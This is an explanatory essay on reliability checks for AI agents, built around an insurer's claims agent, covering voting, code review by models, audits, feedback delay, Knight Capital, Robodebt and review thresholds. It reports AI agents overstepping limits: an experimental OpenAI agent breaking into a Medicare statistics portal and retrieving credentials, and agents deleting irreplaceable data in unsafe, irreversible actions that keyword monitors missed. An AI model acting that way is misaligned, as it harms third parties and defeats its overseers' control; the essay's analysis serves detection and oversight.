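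In Li and Hai's model, voters' errors are correlated because cases vary in how hard they are for everyone. If each voter is right with probability *p*, the majority of an unlimited number of voters is still wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the voters' underlying scores for a case. Models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6. At that correlation, an unlimited number of agents that are each right 98% of the time would still get 0.4% of claims wrong, or 40 a month. Taking the majority of three answers from one model barely reduced the loss, because the median correlation between its answers was 1.00.

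The way votes are collected can also affect the result. *Selective Verification* describes an arrangement in which nine voters report in groups of three, and each group passes on either its majority verdict or its vote count. Passing on counts gives the same result as a direct vote, but passing on verdicts can change it, because four wrong votes are enough to win two of the three groups. If voters are independent and each is wrong 2% of the time, a majority of group verdicts is wrong about eleven times as often as a direct majority of nine, although both error rates are tiny.

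### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure.

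MAKER uses a separate language model call for each move. The model receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It receives no other history, so accumulated text from earlier moves can't make its answers worse. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and cheap.

Several calls answer the same step, and the system accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the accepted answer is right with probability

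1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The chance of getting every step right is the chance of getting one step right raised to the power of the number of steps. If one vote in a thousand is wrong, a run of a million steps without voting is practically certain to fail. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

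Requiring one answer to lead by a set number of votes also reduces the number needed, because the system collects more only when answers differ. If the insurer's agents were independent and each wrong on 2% of claims, requiring a lead of two would take an average of 2.1 votes per claim and leave an error rate of 0.04%. Taking the majority of three votes on every claim would use more votes and leave an error rate of 0.12%.

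MAKER also discards suspect answers before they count as votes. It rejects any answer longer than 750 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Discarding the long answers hardly changed the average error rate, because they were rare, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. That number had been well above the one or two expected if errors were independent.

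The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps. But the run took more than three million calls for a puzzle that a short conventional program solves at almost no cost. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a long plan. The cost stays this low only if the steps are small. If an agent made 1,000 moves per call with a 1% error rate per move, two calls would rarely produce the same correct sequence, and by the paper's formula the total cost would be more than 10,000 times higher.

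The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the strategy is known, the position contains everything the model needs, and two answers either match exactly or don't. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance, because they knew the right move at every step. Even so, one step needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers at that step, the model had read a peg's list of discs from the wrong end. An earlier trial of 10,000 random steps, run twice, had found no step that was wrong both times, so even a large sample missed a rare case in which the model tended to repeat its mistake.

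### Less orderly tasks

Voting on small steps fails much sooner when some steps are hard. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried a voting scheme like MAKER's on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 143 moves but only 16% of those with 168. The model almost always got most steps right, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, and on those steps extra votes only confirmed the wrong answer. The hard steps differed between models, which suggests that mixing models would help.

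Their own method accepts the answer to a step if all the answers agree. Otherwise, the model works out the next eight moves, which can reveal that a plausible move leads to a contradiction, and the system votes on those longer answers. This solved 56% of the 168-move puzzles and 76% of the 195-move puzzles. The method depends on hard steps producing at least some disagreement, because the system accepts a unanimous wrong answer without working out the moves that follow.

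*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) tested splitting a task among agents without voting, on work closer to insurance. The agents decided how value-added tax applied to 40 invented cross-border sales, which involves classifying the goods, finding the country and rate, and deciding who pays. One agent doing all the steps was right 72% of the time, five narrow agents 77%, and two intermediate arrangements 83%. The pilot was small and did not meet the threshold Santos had set in advance for showing that an intermediate split is best. When he inserted one false but correctly formatted record, every arrangement did worse, and the most finely divided one declined most, perhaps because an agent that sees only its own step has little to compare such a record with.

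### Deterministic checks

A fixed rule can remove repeated errors that a vote would accept. In *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026), image and video models solve puzzles by drawing the moves. On Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares, the models repeated the same illegal pushes, so voting stopped helping. A program that discarded attempts with illegal pushes before the vote raised the share of solved levels to 84.7%. The program checked the pushes against the game's rules and didn't need the solution.

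In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) compared fixed checks with an AI auditor in his own auditing system. A program checked whether the numbers in scientific reports matched the files they came from. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their sources, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same false result. The AI auditor, which was not limited to matching numbers, flagged 23 of those 25. In a separate test on data with planted faults, a program based on the data's documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, the AI auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112.

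Deterministic checks and model reviews are therefore worth combining, but their failures should be handled differently. In Dong's system, a failed deterministic check blocks the work even if the model finds no problem. If only the model finds a problem, the work is either blocked or sent to a person, as the project chooses. An insurer could likewise stop every payment for damage outside the dates of cover, but investigate further when a model flags a repair bill as suspicious.

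### AI reviewers of plausible but wrong code

Many decisions have no complete deterministic check, so companies use a second model to review the first one's work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on 90 patches (code changes) that AI agents had written to fix reported issues in Django, a Python web framework. Every patch had passed a benchmark's original tests, but stronger tests and a recheck of the labels classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that includes this kind of review.

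Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. They could read and run the code but couldn't see the stronger tests or the official fix, or look anything up online. Each cell in the table lists results from low to high effort.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
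|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37, 26, 25 | 2, 2, 2 | $0.044, $0.095, $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36, 33, 27 | 2, 3, 3 | $0.023, $0.027, $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43, 35, 28 | 2, 7, 4 | $0.002, $0.004, $0.008 |

Even the best setting missed 45% of the wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong before review, Opus at high effort raises the share of correct patches among those accepted from 83% to 91%. More effort helped every model, but for Opus nearly all the gain came between low and medium, where each additional wrong patch caught cost $0.41. Moving from medium to high caught one more, for $2.30. Haiku, the cheapest model, gained about as much from medium to high as from low to medium. Only the Opus analysis was preregistered (the researchers published its plan before collecting the data).

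In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the defect that the stronger test detected. Some of these acceptances may be defensible, because a Claude model that later examined the labels judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue did not require what the failing test checked. Opus at high effort still accepted 8 of the other 23 patches. With so few patches left, the benefit of high effort over low was no longer statistically clear for any model.

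Two reviewers together caught more wrong patches than either did alone, but fewer than they would have if their misses had been independent. Of 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort stopped 29 and Haiku at high effort stopped 27, with 22 in common. Rejecting a patch when either objected would have let 21 through, compared with 26 for Opus alone. Independent misses would have let only 13 through, so the coincident-failure ratio was about 1.6.

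Asking one reviewer again also tends to miss many of the same faults. When Dong had a model from another vendor review 110 faulty programs, a single reading caught 10.7% of them. Eight readings, counting a program as flagged if any reading objected, caught 30% but also flagged 16% of correct programs. Eight independent readings with the same average catch rate would have caught about 60% of the faulty programs.

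### Agreement on a wrong specification

A vote can't correct a wrong specification, such as the insurer's instruction to refuse storm claims reported after 30 days when the policy allows 60. The insurer's measured error rate won't reveal the mistake either if the insurer scores decisions against the same instructions.

Formally proving that programs are equivalent does not prevent them from agreeing on a wrong answer. In *Galápagos*, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite 30 existing functions in different ways, and kept the 234 versions that another program could prove equivalent to the originals. Running several versions of a function together guards against compilers that translate code incorrectly, because a faulty translation is unlikely to affect every version in the same way. But the proof only compares each version with the original function, so any mistake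 in the original is repeated in every version, and their outputs still agree.

Incomplete specifications cause a related problem. The first three groups of AI auditors all missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs that Dong studied. Two models later judged that in 44 of these, the written task did not determine the result that the hidden tests expected. The auditor's objections also depended on how it understood the task. When the instructions for scientific code opened with the whole research problem, the auditor flagged 69% of correct programs, some of them because they solved only one step of it. Naming the single step as the task reduced this to 36%, but the auditor also caught fewer of the faulty programs, 73% instead of 88%.

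Comparing outputs can reveal a wrong specification only if at least one party works from a different source. The insurer could give one agent the policy and the others its internal instructions. That agent would then disagree with the others on a claim made on day 45, and similar claims would produce disagreements over the same clause. This would expose mistakes made in turning the policy into instructions, but it would not detect errors in the policy, which may differ from what the insurer's advertising promised.

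### When outputs disagree

Sending two agents' disagreements to a person can leave fewer errors than adding a third agent and taking a vote. Under the beta-factor assumptions above, two agents disagree on 274 of 10,000 claims and are both wrong on 62. If a person decides the 274 correctly, 62 errors remain, compared with 66 when three agents vote without a person. If a person also decided the claims on which the three agents disagree, they would review 412 claims and remove only 6 of the 66 errors, because the agents are unanimous on the other 60.

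Holding the action is the simplest response, and it suits a disagreement that more information may soon resolve. By default, Dong's system returns blocked work to the model that wrote it for up to three rounds of revision. But a family with a damaged roof needs the money now, and holding its claim for a month may be almost as harmful as refusing it.

Taking the safer action works only if one option is clearly safer. The revised MCAS switches itself off, and a program built with *Galápagos* stops running when its versions disagree. Neither paying nor refusing an insurance claim is always safe, but the insurer can sometimes take a smaller step, such as paying for an emergency roof cover while it examines the rest of the claim.

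Additional evidence is most useful when it differs from what the agents have already seen. MAKER can query the same model again because most of the model's errors are random slips. On the hard steps of Checkers Jumping, looking further ahead succeeded where repeating the question failed. If two agents disagree about whether a storm or poor maintenance damaged a roof, the insurer will probably learn more from a weather record or a new photograph than from a third agent reading the same report.

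If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the claim has to go to a person with the authority to decide it, provided the stakes justify that person's time. The insurer should also record whether the disagreement came from an agent's mistake, a missing fact or an unclear rule, because clarifying a rule can prevent the same problem on later claims.

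## How quickly an error is found and corrected

Some errors pass every check, and the harm they do then depends on how long they last. A feedback loop limits that time. It has four steps: the system acts, someone observes the result, compares it with what should have happened, and corrects the process if the two differ. Detection delay is the time between an error and its discovery. Correction takes further time, and a repeated fault keeps doing harm until someone stops it:

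harm = errors per day × loss per error × days until the fault stops

Suppose the insurer's mistaken 30-day instruction for storm claims makes the agent wrongly refuse 1% of all claims, adding 100 errors a month to its usual 200. If each wrong refusal costs a customer $3,000, the harm grows by $10,000 a day. The total is $30,000 if the insurer corrects the instruction after three days and $1.8 million if it takes six months. Halving the delay prevents as much harm as halving the number of errors the instruction causes each month. Finding an isolated error early helps only the one customer affected, because the same cause produces no further errors.

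### Random audits

The insurer can look for such faults by having someone re-examine a random sample of finished claims. If a fault affects a share *f* of claims, a sample of *n* contains at least one affected claim with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fault spoils 1% of claims, an audit of 100 claims has a 63% chance of including a spoiled one, and an audit of 300 has a 95% chance. If the fault spoils a fraction *f* of claims, a 95% chance requires auditing about 3/*f* claims. For a fault that spoils one claim in a thousand, that is about 3,000 claims, or ten months of auditing at 300 a month.

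The auditor also has to recognise an affected claim, which here means checking claims against the policy itself. An auditor who does this but overlooks half of the affected claims has a 78% chance of noticing at least one in a sample of 300. That sample will also contain about six of the agent's ordinary errors, so a single wrongly refused storm claim may look like another ordinary error. Two would suggest a common cause. The chance that a sample contains at least two is 80% for 300 claims, but only 26% for 100.

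Spreading the audit over the month shortens the delay without increasing the number of claims the auditor reads. If the fault begins on the first of the month and the auditor reads ten claims a day, they will find the first affected claim after about ten days on average. An auditor who reads all 300 claims at the end of the month can't find the fault until then.

### Delay within a task

Delay in correcting an error also does harm within a single claim. If the agent opens the wrong version of the policy early on, it will later apply the wrong excess and exclusions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this pattern in AI agents, which reuse an early table, plan or assumption as if it were correct and can reach a consistent but wrong result. The simple formula for success over many steps does not account for this.

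Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by AI agents in which human annotators marked the first mistake. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in general computer use. After a wrong step, these figures rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. The increase doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, since a hard task can also produce several wrong steps in a row.

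In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

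The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models remained almost perfectly accurate, so the length of the conversation alone did little to reduce their accuracy. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

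Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The task is artificial, but the researchers also read records of failed runs from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though it is often debatable which steps in such tasks are wrong.

Reasoning has not fully removed the problem from 2026 models. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to verify it, and asked for a new one. Most of the openly available models tested lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy on competition mathematics. OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set of problems. GPT-5 lost less than one point on that set but six on another, and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing on two of the four sets and three to four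 points on the others. Each set held only 10 to 21 problems, and the test differs from Sinha's because the wrong solutions came from other models. Telling the openly available models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy.

Two other studies find the effect in recent models. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on a problem only partly predicted its accuracy on the same problem after an earlier wrong answer, with a rank correlation of 0.52. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples of GPT-5.2 repeating errors from its own earlier replies, which don't show how often this happens. All three studies predate the strongest current models. The evidence suggests that better models are less susceptible to the effect but not immune.

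An agent that has made an error may do better to restart than to continue with the failed attempt in its context. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, a model made fewer mistakes when it was given only its most recent turns. This worked because the task required only the latest total. A claims agent needs more of the history, so the insurer could restart it with only the facts that a check has already confirmed.

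Someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected, and agents often don't. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, agents never acknowledged their first mistake in 38.5% of cases. When nothing visibly failed, they noticed it about one time in seven. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct.

Feedback from outside the agent made a large difference. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of those tasks, because tests exposed the errors and confirmed the repairs. Agents doing general computer work usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had no comparable way to check a repair. The two kinds of task differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Still, an insurer would do well to let its agent run the date-comparison program while handling a claim,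 rather than only afterwards.

A second AI model is a weaker source of such feedback. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Scout, to find mistakes. Using Scout to help choose among an agent's finished attempts raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of computer tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks.

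### Knight Capital

Two failures from before modern AI show how finding and correcting errors can fail at different points. Knight Capital's trading software followed fixed rules and Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's income, but both made large numbers of decisions without a person approving each one.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

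Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signaled to this code that an order was complete, and did not retest the code. In July 2012 technicians installed a new program that reused the old code's activation switch, but they missed one of eight servers. No second person checked the installation. When trading began, the switch activated the old code on that server, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

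Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the router and the old code. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. At the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

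Knight's staff noticed almost at once that something was wrong, but the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes they took to find the cause and stop it. The router continued to trade while they searched. In one attempted repair, they removed the new program from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

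### Robodebt

Robodebt went on for years despite loud complaints. The Australian government launched it in mid-2015 to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. If they had claimed unemployment benefits in the second half, the scheme could demand the money back even though they had reported their income correctly.

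The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to a summary on the website of the financial regulator APRA (2024). Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called averaging income without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

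According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. The scheme ran for four and a half years, almost three of them after the fault was being publicly debated. A later government, led by a rival party, accused the ministers responsible of ignoring repeated warnings from victims, public servants and lawyers in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Holmes also wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

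More complaints would have helped little, because the managers did not act on the ones they had. An appeal can correct one debt without changing the method that produced it, so the next person receives the same kind of notice. An insurer can reduce this risk by grouping complaints by the rule behind the decision and giving someone outside the claims department the authority to suspend that rule. Neither step would stop managers determined to hide the problem.

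### The Medicare portal

A more recent case did involve modern AI. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. It asked the model to research public spending on medicines, and the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

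| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
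| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on 18 June and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

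Most of the 88 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. It had records of what the agent did, but it began reviewing them only after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. The review covered billions of runs. Records help detect errors sooner only if someone reads them or a program searches them. OpenAI then took another 29 days to send a warning, which went to an inbox for tips from the public.

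The first account of a fault may also be incomplete. In its e-mail, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays a later statement in which OpenAI listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved. In both accounts, OpenAI said the agent did not open individual patients' records.

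### Limiting the harm before discovery

The insurer can't always find a fault quickly, but it can limit how many claims the fault affects, for example by having the agent work in small batches. If the agent decides 300 claims and then waits until an auditor has read a sample, a new fault can affect at most 300 claims before the first inspection. Waiting delays honest claims, so small batches suit the period just after a change better than normal operation.

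Releasing a change to a few cases first has a similar effect. Suppose the insurer gives a new version of its agent 5% of claims, or 500 a month, and auditors read its first 300 decisions. If the new version decides 1% of claims wrongly, the audit has a 95% chance of including at least one error, and only about three customers will have received a wrong decision. If the insurer had switched all claims to the new version and audited ten a day, about 33 customers would have received a wrong decision before the first error appeared in the audit. However, the trial takes 18 days, and its claims have to resemble the rest. A trial in a month without storms will not expose a fault in how the agent handles storm claims.

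Knight had installed its program in stages too, a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the program was for a new type of order that the New York Stock Exchange would not accept until 1 August, so Knight had little chance to see it fail before then. A staged release helps only if each stage handles real cases and someone examines the results before the next one begins.

A stopping rule halts a process automatically when it exceeds a preset limit. Knight's router could have compared the orders it sent with those it had received, and stopped when they no longer matched. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the router. The insurer could halt its agent when the total paid in an hour exceeds any plausible amount, or when the agent refuses ten claims in a row. If 20% of claims are normally refused and the claims are unrelated, the chance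 that a given ten in a row are all refused is about one in ten million.

Automatic rollback goes further and restores the last version that worked. It keeps claims moving, but the old version must still work under current conditions. Knight's attempt failed because removing the new program exposed old code that nobody had tested for years. When the insurer can't be sure of the previous version, it is safer to halt the agent and send urgent claims to clerks. Rollback also affects only future decisions, so the insurer still has to find the customers whom the faulty version refused and, where it can, undo those decisions.

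### Errors that nobody reports

Customers report some errors much more readily than others. A customer who receives too much money has little reason to call, and one whose claim is wrongly refused may believe the refusal or not have time to appeal. The insurer then records the refused claim as closed, just as it would if the refusal were correct.

Suppose the agent rightly refuses 1,900 claims a month, and 5% of those customers, or 95, appeal anyway. The faulty storm instruction adds 100 wrong refusals. If 10% of these customers appeal, the total rises to 105, and the insurer would probably mistake the increase for ordinary variation. If it used appeals to estimate its error rate, it would miss 90 of the 100 wrong refusals and learn least about the customers who find it hardest to complain.

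To get this missing information, the insurer has to investigate some refusals that nobody has challenged, because better handling of appeals can't supply it. Sampling refusals separately also makes the audit more efficient. The 100 wrong refusals are only 1% of all claims but 5% of the 2,000 refusals, so a random sample of 59 refusals has a 95% chance of containing at least one. A sample drawn from all claims would need about 300 for the same chance. Sampling only refusals would miss wrong payments, which need a separate audit.

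Sometimes even an investigation comes too late. If a customer has thrown away the damaged furniture after a refusal, the auditor may never learn whether the claim was honest. The insurer could inspect the damage before deciding a small random share of doubtful claims, and use the results to estimate how often the agent is wrong about the others.

### When fast feedback misleads

Quick signals are usually noisy. With a normal refusal rate of 20%, the rate on a single day's 333 claims varies by chance by about four percentage points in either direction. The storm instruction raises the refusal rate by one point, which is too small to detect in a day's figures. Over a month of 10,000 claims, chance variation shrinks to less than one point, so the rise becomes noticeable. If the insurer halted its agent whenever the daily rate was two standard errors above normal, it would stop a process that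 was working normally about once every 44 days. Hourly and daily limits should therefore be wide enough to catch only large faults, with audits used to find the small ones.

A correction can also overshoot when its effects take time to appear. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 claims a month, and each time a manager loosens its instructions, it pays 50 more a month. Two changes would be enough, but appeals take four weeks to arrive, so a manager who loosens the instructions every week makes four changes before the first one shows up in the figures. The insurer then pays 100 claims a month that it doesn't owe. Waiting to see the effect of each change would avoid this, though customers would receive wrong refusals for longer. When a fault does serious harm, it is better to halt the faulty rule at once and take more time over its replacement.

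Frequent correction can make AI systems less accurate too. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total at every turn, some Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking filled the space available for text and their accuracy later fell sharply. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited, partly because they made new mistakes while rechecking. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answer, its accuracy declined from round to round. Taking a majority vote among the model's separate attempts improved accuracy.

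The most serious objection is that a fast loop needs something easy to measure, and people or systems may then pursue the measurement instead of the goal. Robodebt was meant to save money, and every wrong debt that someone paid looked like a saving. Rahman and colleagues examined agent runs and found that some passed their final test after doing serious damage. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Across all the runs, they found 65 unsafe actions, none necessary for the task and three quarters irreversible. Searching the records for suspicious keywords, a fast automatic check, missed 77% of these actions.

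The same could happen to the insurer if it judged its claims department by the number of appeals, since a longer appeal form would lower that number just as better decisions would. A random audit is slower and more expensive, but it is harder to distort this way because the length of the form doesn't affect whether a refusal was right.

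## What is at stake, and how much checking that justifies

Checks cost money, and an insurer that examined every claim equally closely would spend too much on small claims and too little on large ones. How closely a claim should be examined depends partly on its stakes, meaning how large and widespread the harm would be if the decision were wrong, whoever bears it. Stakes are distinct from the probability that the decision is wrong and from the agent's confidence, which is its own estimate of the probability that it is right.

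Suppose one customer claims $150 for a cracked phone under an ambiguous clause, and the agent has a 20% chance of deciding wrongly. Another claims $400,000 for a burnt-down house under a clear policy, and the chance of a wrong decision is 0.1%. The average loss from error is $30 for the phone and $400 for the house, so the house claim deserves more checking, even though the agent is 200 times less likely to get it wrong. An insurer that sent its clerks only the claims the agent was unsure about would have them check the phone claim but not the house claim.

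### When a review pays for itself

A review is worthwhile when the loss it prevents on average exceeds its cost:

probability of error × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review

The insurer's agent is wrong on 2% of claims. If a clerk catches 80% of the errors and a review costs $10, reviewing pays when an error would cost more than $625, which is 10 / (0.02 × 0.8). The threshold depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. In an experiment covered in the section on human judgement, people caught only 13.6%, which would raise the threshold to about $3,700.

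Suppose an error costs $200 on 6,000 of the monthly claims, $2,000 on 3,000 and $10,000 on the remaining 1,000. The table shows the average loss each $10 review prevents, assuming that a second clerk also catches 80% of errors, independently of the first.

| Loss if wrong | Claims a month | Prevented by a first review | Prevented by a second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 6,000 | $3.20 | $0.64 |
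| $2,000 | 3,000 | $32 | $6.40 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | $160 | $32 |

The smallest claims don't justify a review, the middle group justifies one and the largest justify two. Reviewing all 10,000 claims once would cost $100,000 a month and prevent $275,200 in losses. Reviewing only the 4,000 larger ones would cost $40,000 and prevent $256,000. The value of a second review depends on how independent it is of the first. If the second clerk catches only 20% of the errors the first one missed, a second review of a $10,000 claim prevents just $8 in losses, less than the $10 it costs.

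Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. If a clerk can overturn decisions, the cost side of the rule has to include right decisions that the clerk changes to wrong ones:

cost of review + (1 − probability of error) × share of right decisions overturned × loss per overturned decision

If overturning a right decision does as much harm as missing an error, and a clerk who catches 80% of errors also overturns 1% of right decisions, the threshold rises from $625 to about $1,600. A clerk who overturns more than 1.6% of right decisions does more harm than good however large the claim, because there are 49 right decisions for every wrong one. If every objection reversed the agent's decision, the clerk in the first section, who objected to 5% of right decisions, would correct 180 errors a month and create 490.

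An objection should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone changes the decision. That clerk catches 90% of errors and stops 670 claims a month. If a closer look costs $30 and always reaches the right answer, it adds about $2 to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold from $556 to $667.

### Chow's rule

Using 2% for every claim ignores that some claims are harder than others. If the agent attaches a probability to each decision, the insurer can let it decide the clear claims and refer the doubtful ones for review. Researchers call this a reject option. Chow (1957) designed a character-recognition system by assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and in 1970 he published what is now called Chow's rule.

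Under Chow's rule, a system declines to answer when the probability of its most likely answer is at most 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of a rejection as a fraction of the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and *c* = 0.2. The system answers only if one of them has a probability above 80%. It answers whether that probability is 88% or 96%, so the estimate has to be accurate only near the threshold.

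The insurer's review rule is the same rule with an imperfect reviewer. A $10 review of a decision that could lose $2,000 gives *c* = 0.005. The clerk catches 80% of errors, so the agent should decide alone only if its probability of error is below 0.005/0.8, or 0.625%. The limit is 6.25% for a $200 loss and 0.125% for a $10,000 loss. A single confidence threshold for all claims would therefore be wrong for most of them. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this by stating Chow's rule with a rejection cost that can vary from case to case.

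All of this requires the agent's confidence to be calibrated, meaning that decisions it makes with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Suppose the agent reports 99.5% confidence on 1,000 of the $2,000 claims. The implied error rate of 0.5% is below the limit, so no clerk reviews them. If the agent is actually wrong on 5% of these claims, the errors cost $100,000. Reviewing them all would have cost $10,000 and prevented $80,000 of that loss.

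Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. They proposed separate thresholds for different classes, so the insurer could use one for payments and another for refusals. In *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, Tortorella (2007) compared Chow's rule with one based on the ROC curve, which plots a classifier's correct detections against its false alarms. He also found experimentally that Chow's rule is unsuitable when the probability estimates are unreliable.

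The insurer can correct for poor calibration by auditing finished claims and replacing the agent's stated confidence with the error rate measured at that level of confidence. This works for small claims but is slow for large ones. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.125%, the insurer would have to audit about 2,400 claims and find no errors, and it has only 1,000 of the largest claims a month. Until it has that evidence, it should review all of the largest claims, regardless of the agent's confidence. Even well-calibrated confidence won't reveal a wrong specification, such as the 30-day limit for storm claims.

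### Where the average loss misleads

The review rule treats a small chance of a huge loss the same as frequent small losses with the same average cost. A fault that produces 100 wrong refusals a month at $3,000 each costs $300,000 a month. A 1-in-1,000 monthly chance of losing $300 million has the same average cost, but an insurer with $100 million in reserves can survive only the first. The insurer also can't verify the 1-in-1,000 figure from experience, because that would take about 3,000 months without such a loss. When the worst outcome would ruin the insurer or its customers, it is safer to limit that outcome directly, for example by capping what the agent can pay out in a day.

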